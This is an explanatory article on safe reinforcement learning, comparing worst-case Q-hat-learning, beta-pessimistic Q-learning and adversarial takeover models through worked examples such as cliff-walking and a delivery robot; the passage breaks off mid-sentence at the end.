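# Safe reinforcement learning: worst-case, pessimistic, constrained and neuro-inspired methods

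## Reinforcement learning and the ways to make it safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists many uses for it, including board games, robots, traffic signals, power grids and recommender systems. The usual goal is the highest reward on average, which a program can reach in unacceptable ways. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a drone that achieves high data throughput by flying too close to obstacles and a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly.

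Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep a learning system from damaging itself or the people and things around it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters, whether during learning, later use, or both.

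### States, actions and returns

The learning program is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a new state s′. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such a problem, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function P(s′ | s, a). The transition function gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include any past information that still affects what happens next. For a mobile robot, the state may need to include battery level as well as position, since a search that is harmless on a full battery can strand the robot on a low one.

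The boundary between agent and environment is the limit of the agent's control, so it can lie inside a robot's body. The robot's motors and joints usually count as part of the environment because they may fail to do what the agent commands.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

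G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Losses shrink in the same way, so a loss of 100 on the twenty-first step lowers the return by only about 12. Heavy discounting can therefore leave a distant disaster with little effect on the return.

The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return an agent expects from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act well without a model of its environment by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

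### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates those values from experience. The agent begins with a table of guesses. After each step it corrects one entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in the new state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, made one step later, when the reward and the new state are known. The expression in brackets, the new estimate minus the old one, is the temporal-difference error. It is positive when the action turned out better than the old estimate and negative when it turned out worse. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the table entry moves towards the new estimate.

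Suppose the old entry is 4, the reward is −1, the best entry in the new state is 10, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.5. The new estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the temporal-difference error is 8 − 4 = 4 and the entry rises to 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Over many visits, these corrections spread the effect of a reward or loss from the state where it occurs back to the states that lead there.

Several safe methods replace the maximum in the formula. The maximum gives the next state the value it would have if the agent acted in the best possible way from then on. The agent usually does not act this way during learning, because it also has to try actions whose value it does not yet know. A common rule for trying them is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest Q-value. Another is the softmax rule, which gives every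 action some probability and favours those with higher Q-values.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges with probability 1 to the Q-values of an optimal policy if rewards are bounded, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker sampling conditions. This is awkward for safety because an agent that meets these conditions keeps taking harmful actions along with good ones.

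### The cliff-walking task

Researchers have tested several safe methods on a small grid world that illustrates the difficulty. The usual version has four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, moving one square up, down, left or right at a time. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. Each ordinary step carries a penalty of 1. Stepping onto the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting. In the basic task every move succeeds, but some experiments add random disturbances.

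The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. A detour along the top row takes 17 steps. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which is correct for an agent that never moves at random. With ε fixed at 0.1, however, the agent has a one in forty chance at each step of moving randomly in any given direction. From eleven squares on the edge route, a move in one of those directions ends in a fall, so roughly one crossing in four fails.

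Sarsa is similar to Q-learning, but its update uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum Q-value. Random moves therefore lower the estimated value of the squares beside the cliff, and Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. It collects more reward per attempt than Q-learning during learning, even though Q-learning has the better estimate of the optimal policy. If ε falls gradually to zero, both end up on the shortest route. Sarsa still maximises an average, and it avoids the cliff's edge only because that average includes the effects of the agent's random moves.

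### How an average can favour a rare disaster

Even an agent that accounts for slips can choose a dangerous route if it maximises average return. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. One always yields a return of 10. The other yields 12 on 99 trips out of 100 and −100 on the remaining one, when the robot runs into someone. The risky route's average return is 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88, so the agent takes it every time, causing about ten collisions per thousand trips on average.

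A designer could make the safe route the better choice by increasing the penalty for a collision. In this example the penalty would have to exceed 188, and it would have to be far higher if collisions were ten times rarer. With any finite penalty, the agent will accept the harm if it is rare enough. This is part of why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats safety as more than another reward term.

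García and Fernández reproduce a starker case that Matthias Heger published in 1994. One policy has an average return of 311 + 2γ and a lowest possible return of 44 + 2γ. For the other policy, both figures are 310 + 2γ. The usual criterion selects the first policy because its average is higher by 1, even though its worst case is lower by 266.

### Three sources of danger

In the delivery example, the robot has the correct probabilities and full control of its actions, so the harm comes only from chance. Real agents also face harm from not having the correct probabilities and from losing control of their actions. A method that protects against one of these three dangers may not protect against the others.

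An agent can repeat the same action in the same state and get a different outcome by chance. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, which *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the unknowns that differ each time someone repeats an experiment. Longer training does not reduce it. On the cliff, an agent may know exactly how often gusts of wind come and still fall because of one. García and Fernández call this kind of uncertainty inherent, and point out that because of it, even a policy with the best possible average may sometimes do badly.

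Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from what the agent does not know, such as where the edge is or how often the wind blows. More or better data can reduce it. García and Fernández use the term parameter uncertainty when the transition probabilities are not known exactly, which they attribute to noisy data, too few examples, or a world that changes while the policy is running. Rare disasters make this uncertainty worse. A robot that has taken the risky delivery route fifty times has about a 60 per cent chance of never having had the collision. Its estimate for that route would then be 12, and nothing in its data would show the danger. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe policy updates, links safe exploration to epistemic uncertainty about regions where data are scarce.

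An agent may lose control of its future actions because it explores at random, chooses badly, malfunctions or is taken over by an attacker. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, with systems such as power grids in mind. In their model, another controller takes over the next decision with a set probability. The agent values the next state partly by its own best action and partly by the other controller's action, which in the worst case is the most damaging one available. The agent can therefore learn a robust policy without ever experiencing an attack.

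Whether a takeover counts as chance or as loss of control depends partly on how the modeller sets up the problem. Klima and colleagues note that the state could include who is in command, which would double the number of states and make a takeover one more random event in the environment. They keep the takeover probability separate because it is an assumption inside the agent, which the designer can set before any attack has occurred, whereas transition probabilities are properties of the environment.

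The three dangers also affect different parts of the Q-learning update. The next state s′ depends partly on chance, and the update averages over the results. With ignorance, the samples behind that average may be too few or may predate a change in the environment. Loss of control makes the maximum over next actions too high. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, compare safe methods similarly, by whether they protect against uncertain future control, a wrong model of the environment, the low end of the range of returns, or a separately measured cost.

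*Fuz-RL* (2026) reports tests on simulated carts and quadcopters that perturb the agent's observations, its actions and the way the environment responds. The tests perturb each separately and then all three together, because the combined effect is not just the sum of the separate ones.

### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

A policy that is safe after training may have acted unsafely during training. In one experiment in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a strong standard algorithm spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass, which counted as unsafe, before it reached the best return in its environment. Even then it did not avoid the grass entirely, because its training rewarded return but not staying off the grass. The methods it was compared with trained entirely inside a learned simulator, so they entered no unsafe states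 in the real environment during training. This moves the risk to deployment, where safety depends on how well the simulator matches the real environment.

Whether safety matters more during learning or afterwards depends on how people use the system. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) considers agents that finish training before deployment, which it calls the most common approach for current AI systems. It studies how these agents act when they meet something unfamiliar. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with agents that learn during deployment. The consequences of any action these agents take are uncertain, so every interaction is in effect exploration and may end in catastrophe.

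The distinction between safe training and a safe final policy applies to language models too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that a training method can break its harmlessness limits along the way even if it converges to a policy that meets them, and that people may evaluate or even deploy the intermediate policies. They therefore define safe exploration as requiring every policy the algorithm runs to collect data to satisfy all the constraints, including policies it runs only to estimate the direction of the next update.

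Singh, Barto and colleagues warned in 1993 that exploration might have unsafe or even catastrophic results. The cliff-walking task understates this danger, because an agent that falls loses 100 points and tries again. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. An agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. They conclude that in high-risk environments no agent can avoid every bad state without some knowledge from outside its own experience.

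García and Fernández's survey divides safe reinforcement learning methods into two broad strategies. The first changes the optimisation criterion, which is what the agent tries to maximise. The agent may judge a policy by its worst return, subtract a measure of risk from the average return, or maximise return subject to a constraint. The second keeps the criterion and changes the exploration process, which is how the agent chooses actions while it learns. A designer can supply initial knowledge, let the agent learn from a teacher's demonstrations or advice, or use a risk measure to steer it away from dangerous actions. García and Fernández acknowledge that the strategies overlap, because a new criterion also changes exploration. For example, an agent that assigns a low value to the squares beside the cliff will walk there less often while it learns.

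## Q-hat-learning and the worst possible outcome

The most direct change of criterion is to judge a policy by the lowest return it could produce, whatever its average. This worst-case, or minimax, criterion is older than reinforcement learning. In *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, Szepesvári (1998) finds a version of it in a book by Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming. In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) warned that the expected value can be a "treacherous" basis for decisions and presented Q-hat-learning (Q̂-learning), a worst-case counterpart to Q-learning.

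### The objective and the update

The agent looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over w of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where w stands for any sequence of states and actions that can occur under π. Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the probability of a sequence matters here only in being zero or not zero. A one-in-two event and a one-in-a-billion event count the same.

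Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, express the criterion one step at a time. For Q-values, it becomes

Q̂*(s, a) = min [r + γ max Q̂*(s′, a′)]

where the minimum covers every next state s′ that action a could lead to. The maximum over the agent's next actions a′ is the same as in Q-learning. The formula therefore assumes the worst about chance but also assumes that the agent will stay in control and act well afterwards. It offers no protection against a malfunction or an attacker who chooses the agent's actions.

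Q-hat-learning finds these values from experience, without a model of the environment. After each step, the agent updates one entry:

Q̂(s, a) ← min(Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′))

Suppose the old entry is 10, the reward is −1, γ is 0.9 and the best entry in the new state is 5. The new estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the entry drops to 3.5. If the same action later leads to a state whose best entry is 20, the new estimate is 17, but the entry stays at 3.5. Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 would have raised it to 10.25.

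The update keeps the smaller of two numbers, so an entry can never rise. If it starts below the true worst-case value, it stays too low. The table therefore has to start high. Szepesvári gives a safe starting value that, in terms of rewards, is M/(1 − γ), where M is the largest absolute value a reward can have. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, every entry could start at 10.

Entries that start at or above their true worst-case values also never fall below them. As long as every entry for the next state is at or above its true value, the new estimate is at least as high as the true value of the observed transition. That value is at least as high as the value of the worst possible transition, which is the entry's correct value. The table therefore approaches the correct values from above. Szepesvári proved that it converges to them if there are finitely many states and actions and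 the agent updates every entry infinitely often.

The update has no learning rate because it keeps a minimum instead of an average. Q-learning has to blend many samples because an average depends on how often each outcome occurs. A minimum does not depend on frequency, so the agent needs to see the worst transition only once after the values of later states have settled. However, a single bad transition lowers the entry permanently. If a bridge collapses under a robot and engineers then rebuild it, the robot's entry for crossing the bridge will not recover.

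### Costs and rewards

Heger's paper uses costs, so its agent minimises the highest possible total cost. In that form the signs are reversed and the update becomes

Q̂(s, a) ← max(Q̂(s, a), c + γ min Q̂(s′, a′))

where c is the cost of the step. Entries start low and can only rise. The inner minimum is the agent's best next action, and the pessimism comes from the outer maximum. It is easy to confuse the two. *SQT* (2024), a paper on a related algorithm, prints the cost version and labels the inner minimum "pessimistic". Anyone who used that formula with rewards would get an agent that assumes good luck and bad decisions, the opposite of what Heger intended.

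### The first disaster

In the delivery robot example from the previous section, the safe route yields 10 and the risky route yields 12, except on the one trip in a hundred that ends in a collision, which yields −100. Suppose the Q-hat entries for both routes start at 20 and the robot always takes the route with the higher entry. After it has tried each route once without a collision, the entries are 10 and 12. It then keeps taking the risky route until the first collision, which comes after about a hundred trips on average. The risky route's entry drops to −100, and the robot takes the safe route from then on.

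The robot still has to cause one collision. This is a large improvement on an agent that maximises average return, which would keep causing them. García and Fernández describe Q̂ as essentially a lower bound on value, which is true once the table is finished but not during learning. Before the collision, the table's entry for the risky route is 12, higher than the route's true average of 10.88.

A designer who knows about the danger can prevent the first collision by setting the risky route's starting value to −100. Starting values must be at or above the true worst case, and −100 meets that condition. The robot then never takes the route.

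The robot in this example never acts at random. Szepesvári reports having shown in earlier work that, under the worst-case criterion, an agent can still reach an optimal policy if it always takes the action that currently looks best. If the highest entry is too high, repeating that action eventually produces a worse outcome, which lowers the entry. If the entry is correct, no other action can have a better worst case, because the other entries are lower and may also be too high. Ordinary Q-learning has no such guarantee and relies on continued exploration.

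### Heger's example

Heger's example, which the previous section introduced, has three states and two policies, π and μ:

| | Policy π | Policy μ |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 311 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |
| Lowest possible return | 44 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

The usual criterion selects π, and the worst-case criterion selects μ. The term 2γ appears in all four figures, so the discount factor does not affect either choice. The average and lowest returns of μ are equal, so μ always yields the same return. Choosing μ lowers the average return by 1 but avoids a possible shortfall of 266.

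Whether this insurance is worthwhile depends on how often the shortfall occurs. Suppose π had only two possible returns. If the low one occurred one time in ten, the other would have to be about 340.7 + 2γ to give the same average, and many people would prefer μ. If the low return occurred one time in a million, the other would be barely above 311 + 2γ. The worst-case criterion selects μ in both cases, even though in the second an agent following μ would give up about a million points over a million attempts to avoid one loss of about 267.

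### Events of negligible probability

The main objection to the worst-case criterion is that it is too restrictive in general, because it takes account of severe but extremely rare events that may never happen. García and Fernández make this point and credit it to Mihatsch and Neuneier. The criterion also depends only on the minimum return. If one route always yields 10 and another yields 1,000 except on one trip in ten million, when it yields 9, the criterion selects the first.

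The problem grows with the number of steps. If a gust of wind has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a robot at each step, the worst case over ten steps is ten gusts in a row, with a probability of one in 10²⁰. If every route could end in the same disaster, however improbable, they may all have the same worst-case value, and the criterion then cannot rank them. Chris Gaskett ran tests on a version of the cliff-walking task with random disturbances and found pessimism so extreme that it could do more harm than good.

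One advantage of ignoring probabilities is that the agent does not have to estimate them. Littman and Szepesvári show that an agent can also learn a model of its environment and use it to plan for the worst case, provided the model eventually identifies which transitions are possible. They suggest giving a transition zero probability until the agent has observed it. The common statistical practice of giving every unseen event a small probability would be ruinous here, because every action could then appear to lead straight to the worst state.

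### Ignoring outcomes rarer than alpha

Heger also proposed a less strict criterion in 1994, the α-value. According to García and Fernández, the agent ignores returns below the α-value because they occur with a probability of less than α, and it judges the policy by the worst remaining return. With an α of 0.05, the delivery robot ignores the collision, values the risky route at 12, and takes it. With an α of 0.005, the robot counts the collision, values the risky route at −100, and takes the safe route.

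The robot's route in this example therefore depends on α, not on the size of the ignored loss. With α at 0.05, the robot would take the risky route even if a collision carried a penalty of a million points. The route also depends on what counts as one attempt. A 1 per cent chance of collision per trip becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision in a hundred trips, so with α at 0.05 the robot ignores the danger if the return covers one trip but not if it covers a hundred.

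A running minimum cannot compute an α-value because it does not record how often the agent saw each outcome. The α-value is essentially a quantile of the return, called value at risk in finance. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites recent model-free methods that learn optimal policies for value at risk, and notes that the best policy may depend on the agent's history as well as its current state. Unlike value at risk, conditional value at risk averages over the worst outcomes, so it depends on how large the rare losses are.

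### The best average with a limited worst case

Coraluppi and Marcus combine the two criteria. Their mixed objective is to minimise expected cost among policies whose worst-case cost stays within a set bound. In terms of rewards, the agent maximises its average return while keeping its lowest possible return at or above a floor. In Heger's example, it would choose π if the floor were 44 + 2γ or lower, and μ if the floor were higher than that, up to 310 + 2γ. A floor of 9 or lower would also allow the route that yields 1,000 on almost every trip and 9 on the rest.

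They compare this with an older approach, risk-sensitive control, which applies an exponential function to the total cost and so penalises variability. Their example has three actions:

- The first costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 1.
- The second costs 0.01, 1.01 or 2.01, almost always 1.01, and averages 1.01.
- The third always costs 1.02.

A mildly risk-averse controller with an exponential utility chooses the second action because its cost varies little, even though the first action has both a lower average cost and a lower worst-case cost. The mixed objective never selects the second action. It selects the first if the bound on cost is at least 2 and the third if the bound is between 1.02 and 2.

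The mixed objective requires a more complicated policy, because the right action depends on how much cost the agent has already incurred. Suppose total cost must not exceed 10, and the first step costs either 2 or 8. In the second step, the agent can choose an action that always costs 2 or gamble on one that usually costs nothing but sometimes costs 6. The gamble is allowed if the first step cost 2, since the total cannot exceed 8, but not if it cost 8, since the total could reach 14. The agent may be in the same state in both cases, so a policy that considers only the current state cannot choose correctly in both.

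When the agent cannot observe its state directly, the number of cases to consider can grow very quickly. Coraluppi and Marcus's upper bound on this number grows at every step by a factor of the number of actions times the number of possible observations. With four actions and five observations, the bound grows about ten trillion-fold in ten steps.

The floor does not entirely remove the objection about negligible probabilities. If some disaster is possible under every policy, the designer must set the floor low enough to allow it, and the floor may then rule out very little.

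### Noise and approximate values

A running minimum is also sensitive to errors in the data. Szepesvári's convergence proof allows noisy costs only if the noise never makes a transition look worse than it is. Ordinary measurement noise can make a reading too high or too low, and the minimum keeps the lowest one. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 10 readings averages about 1.5 below the true reward, and the lowest of 10,000 about 3.9 below. The entry keeps drifting down as the agent collects more data.

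This drift affects the agent's choices because the agent has not tried all actions equally often. A familiar action accumulates more unlucky readings than a new one, so it looks worse even if the two are equally good. The agent then has a reason to act incautiously, abandoning familiar actions for ones it has barely tested.

In large problems, a table with one entry for every state and action becomes too big. State aggregation shrinks the table by letting similar states share an entry, but this adds another source of error. Jiang, Wu and Cybenko (1998), in *Minimax-based reinforcement learning with state aggregation*, developed a convergence theory for Q-hat-learning in this form. Even after convergence, the shared values may not be accurate for each state, because one dangerous state in a group is enough to lower the entry for all of them.

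Neural networks cause a similar problem because an update for one state can change the values of others. If this pushes a value below the true worst case, the minimum prevents later updates to that value from raising it.

Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, examined how much performance an agent loses when its value function contains errors. Earlier work had covered only agents that maximise an average. For instance, *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* shows that small errors cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance when the agent picks the action that looks best. Heger extended this kind of analysis to the worst-case criterion and showed how the two kinds of problem are related.

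*Upper bounds on policy loss* gives a standard form of the bound for average returns. If the estimated value of every state is within ε of the optimal value, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The proof uses the fact that changing the values of the next states by at most ε changes the value of an action by at most γε. This is true for a minimum over next states as well as an average, so the same bound holds for worst-case returns. An error of 1 can reduce the guaranteed return by up to 18 when γ = 0.9, and by up to 198 when γ = 0.99. The bound is useful only while ε stays small, but under normally distributed noise a running minimum can fall without limit.

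## Beta-pessimistic Q-learning

Q-hat-learning assumes the worst random outcomes but also assumes that the agent will act well from the next step on. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Circumstances Beyond Its Control* (2003), Chris Gaskett proposed beta-pessimistic Q-learning, which relaxes the second assumption by an adjustable amount. It values the next state as a weighted average of the values of the agent's best and worst actions there. The pessimism weight, β, is the weight on the worst action and ranges from 0 to 1.

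### The update rule

After each step, the agent corrects one entry in its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ((1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum and the minimum both range over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. With β at 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. Raising β lowers the value of the new state by β times the gap between its best and worst actions. The weight therefore matters most where the worst action is much worse than the best, and has no effect where all actions are equally good.

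The final term subtracts the old value, which makes the entry settle. Without it, the entry would be a running total. If every new estimate were 8 and η were 0.5, the entry would grow by 4 at each visit. Mahajan and Seymour include this term, but García and Fernández omit it when they print the rule.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses β differently. Its "β-pessimistic" policy plans for the worst of a set of world models to which the agent assigns a combined probability of more than β.

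Klima and colleagues study Gaskett's rule under the name Q(κ), with κ in place of β. Here κ is the takeover probability from their model in the first section, the chance at each later step that an adversary chooses the agent's action. The Q-value is the average return, given these possible takeovers, if both the agent and the adversary play optimally. The adversary accounts for later rewards as well as immediate ones, because the lowest Q-value already includes what happens after the agent regains control.

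The agent faces the same risk of a takeover at every step, so even a small β has a large effect over a long task. With β at 0.1, the agent has about a 28 per cent chance of keeping control for twelve steps in a row.

### A choice between an edge and a detour

Suppose a robot can move to the edge of a cliff or onto a detour. Both moves always succeed and give a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. At the edge, the robot's best next action is worth 10 and its worst is worth −100. On the detour, the best is worth 5 and the worst is worth 4.

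| β | Value of moving to the edge | Value of taking the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | −1.9 | 3.41 |
| 0.5 | −41.5 | 3.05 |
| 1 | −91 | 2.6 |

With β at 0.1, the edge state is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so moving there is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The robot prefers the detour once β exceeds about 0.046, the point where 10 − 110β equals 5 − β. That threshold corresponds to a risk of losing control on slightly fewer than one step in twenty.

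The example holds the next values fixed to keep the arithmetic short. In a full learning run they would also depend on β, because the robot could lose control again later.

The robot can respond to the danger only if its table already contains the −100. It can learn this value without experiencing a takeover, but an agent that starts with no knowledge learns it by falling. A table also stores each square separately, so a fall from one edge square does not reveal the value of stepping off from another. As with Q-hat-learning, low starting values for the dangerous actions can prevent some of these falls.

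### Why β = 1 is not the worst-case criterion

García and Fernández write that β = 1 turns the rule into the minimax algorithm, as does Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. The two methods are in fact different. With β at 1, the values that the table approaches satisfy

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [r + γ min Q(s′, a′)]

Beta-pessimistic Q-learning averages over chance outcomes but allows for the agent choosing bad actions later. Q-hat-learning assumes the worst chance outcome and the best later actions. Beta-pessimistic Q-learning therefore misses the risk of rare bad outcomes, while Q-hat-learning misses the risk from the agent's own mistakes.

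The delivery robot from the earlier sections can take a safe route with a certain return of 10 or a risky one that returns 12 or, rarely, −100. If this is the robot's only decision, an adversary has no later action to take over, so the beta rule values the risky route at its average of 10.88 for any β, and the robot takes it. In the cliff example, every move succeeds, so Q-hat-learning has only one outcome to consider for each move. It therefore gives the same values as ordinary Q-learning and sends the robot to the edge.

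| | Lottery: risky route / safe route | Cliff: edge / detour |
|---|---|---|
| Beta rule with β = 1 | **10.88** / 10 | −91 / **2.6** |
| Q-hat-learning | −100 / **10** | **8** / 3.5 |

Bold figures mark each method's choice. A designer worried about both dangers could take the minimum over next states and also mix the best and worst next actions. An agent using this combined rule would avoid both the lottery and the edge, but the rule would be sensitive to events of negligible probability, like the worst-case criterion.

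Law traces the beta rule to the economist Leonid Hurwicz's criterion, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The rules are similar, but Hurwicz's averages over outcomes the decision-maker doesn't control, while Gaskett's averages over the agent's own next actions. In the lottery, Hurwicz's rule would choose the safe route once the weight on the worst outcome exceeded about 0.018, but Gaskett's rule would not choose it at any value of β.

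### Gaskett's experiments

A disturbance that pushes an agent off course, such as a gust of wind, can do the same damage as a bad action, which makes the two dangers harder to separate. Gaskett compared the methods in a cliff world with such disturbances. Law's thesis gives the fullest secondary account of the results.

With Q-hat-learning, an agent that always took the action with the highest value learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square. Law explains that this avoided the penalties for walking a few steps before falling anyway. If a fall is possible on every route, all routes have the same worst ending, so the quickest fall has the smallest total penalty. This reasoning requires γ to be above 0.99 if the penalties are the usual 100 for a fall and 1 for a step, and the attempt ends with the fall. With heavier discounting, the agent would do better to postpone the fall.

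When the agent sometimes acted at random, Q-hat-learning instead found a risky path very close to the edge. According to Law, Gaskett concluded that the worst-case criterion suits games against an opponent but not other problems.

Beta-pessimistic Q-learning with β at 0.5 was about as pessimistic as Q-hat-learning, but its agent sometimes reached the goal, which is weak evidence in the method's favour. García and Fernández report this result in almost the same words as Law, so their survey adds little independent support, and neither they nor Law report how often the agent succeeded. A β of 0.5 is also extreme, since the agent learns as if an adversary controlled half of all future steps. In the edge-and-detour example, a β less than a tenth as large was enough to change the robot's route.

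### Convergence of the table

Klima and colleagues proved that the table converges when the weight is fixed. Their proof uses the theory of generalised Markov decision processes, which Szepesvári and Littman developed to cover many decision criteria at once. The theory splits a criterion into a rule for combining values across the available actions and a rule for combining them across the possible next states. Q(κ) keeps the average over states from ordinary Q-learning and replaces the maximum over actions with the weighted mix.

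Convergence requires both rules to be non-expansions, meaning that they never increase the largest difference between two tables. Suppose two tables differ by at most 10 in any entry. Their highest values for a state then differ by at most 10, as do their lowest values and any weighted average of the highest and lowest. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the largest difference falls to at most 9 after one round of updates and 8.1 after the next. The values therefore converge to the same result from any starting table. Learning from samples also requires the same conditions on rewards and learning rates as ordinary Q-learning.

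This argument holds only when γ is below 1, because otherwise nothing shrinks the difference. Klima and colleagues ran all their experiments with γ at 1, so their proof for a fixed weight does not cover them. The gap is probably harmless there, because with κ at 0.1 an agent on a small grid always has some chance of keeping control long enough to reach the goal, which keeps its expected return finite. If κ were 1, an adversary could keep the agent away from the goal forever, and the undiscounted values would fall without limit.

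Klima and colleagues also proved that the table converges to the ordinary Q-learning values if κ gradually falls to zero. The pessimistic term adds to each update an error of at most γκ times the largest gap between the values of the best and worst actions in any state, so the error disappears as κ does. With a gap of 110, γ at 0.9 and κ at 0.01, the error is at most 0.99. A designer could use this result to make an agent cautious early in training and less so later, but the finished agent would then have no protection against a loss of control.

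Klima and colleagues prove similar results for a variant called Expected Sarsa(κ). It replaces the maximum with the average value of the next action under the agent's own policy, including random exploration, so the agent accounts for its own mistakes as well as the adversary. The proof for a fixed κ also requires a fixed exploration rate, and they leave open whether the method converges if exploration declines.

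### Tests under attack

Klima and colleagues tested both methods against Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa on the cliff-walking task. The agent explored at random 10 per cent of the time, and κ was 0.1. In one version of the task, every chosen action was carried out. In a second, a random action replaced 10 per cent of choices, and in a third, an attacker replaced 10 per cent with the action that had the lowest Q-value.

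Over the first 100 attempts, the pessimistic methods collected more reward than the others, especially under attack. Over 100,000 attempts, they beat Q-learning and Sarsa and did at least as well as Expected Sarsa. The early advantage matters for safety during learning because an agent that falls less often collects more reward.

The second task was a six-by-six grid with puddles, where two learning agents steered one robot, one controlling its vertical movement and the other its horizontal movement. The penalties were the same as in the cliff-walking task, with puddles in place of the cliff. Q-learning found a path of length 6. With κ at 0.01, the path was just as long but stayed further from the puddles. With κ at 0.1, its length rose to 8. With a small weight, the robot can therefore take the safest of several equally short routes, while a larger weight makes it take a longer one.

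In another experiment, the agents trained for 100,000 attempts without attacks and then 50,000 with them. The probability of an attack at each step ranged from 0.001 to 0.2, and κ was set to match it. Q(κ) did best in the puddle world across this range. On the cliff, the pessimistic methods sometimes did no better than Sarsa or Expected Sarsa. Klima and colleagues attribute this to that grid having few paths that are both safe and high in reward, which leaves little room for improvement.

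Real attack rates are rarely known in advance, so the researchers also tested the methods with κ fixed at 0.1 while the true rate varied from 0.025 to 0.2. The pessimistic methods still beat all the others in the puddle world and most of them on the cliff, where Sarsa performed similarly but less consistently. An estimate of the attack rate that is off by a factor of two to four may therefore be good enough. However, the attacker always behaved as the methods assumed, choosing the action with the lowest Q-value.

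### Adversaries for simulated robots

A table cannot list every force that a robot's motor might apply, so Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, used neural networks to extend the idea to such problems. In their probabilistic version, an adversary takes over the action with a set probability, as in Q(κ). They compare this to a sudden push. In a second version, the adversary adds a limited disturbance to every action, which resembles a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

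The probabilistic version always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, but under constant disturbance the agent may have to randomise so that the adversary cannot predict its move. Tessler and colleagues also proved that the probabilistic version is a special case of a robust Markov decision process, in which the agent plans against the worst model in a given set. The designer specifies only the takeover probability, which defines the set.

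Their algorithm trains one network to act and another to attack. They tuned it on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with five training runs per setting and 100 test attempts per trained policy. The tests used body masses that did not appear in training. Takeover probabilities between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best. On most of the other simulated robots, both versions outperformed the standard algorithm, even when nothing disturbed the robot.

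On a pole-balancing task, however, the probabilistic version did worse than the standard algorithm. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings tuned on the hopping robot may not have suited this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

Another experiment let only the agent act during training, while it still learned values that allowed for the adversary. This would expose a real robot to fewer bad actions. But the probabilistic version improved performance only when the adversary actually took some of the actions. Q(κ) on a small grid needs no such attacks during training, but with neural networks the benefit seems to depend partly on the experience that attacks provide. This training therefore suits a simulator better than a physical robot.

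Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, asked how much experience such an agent needs. They considered tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and showed that the best value of a state is

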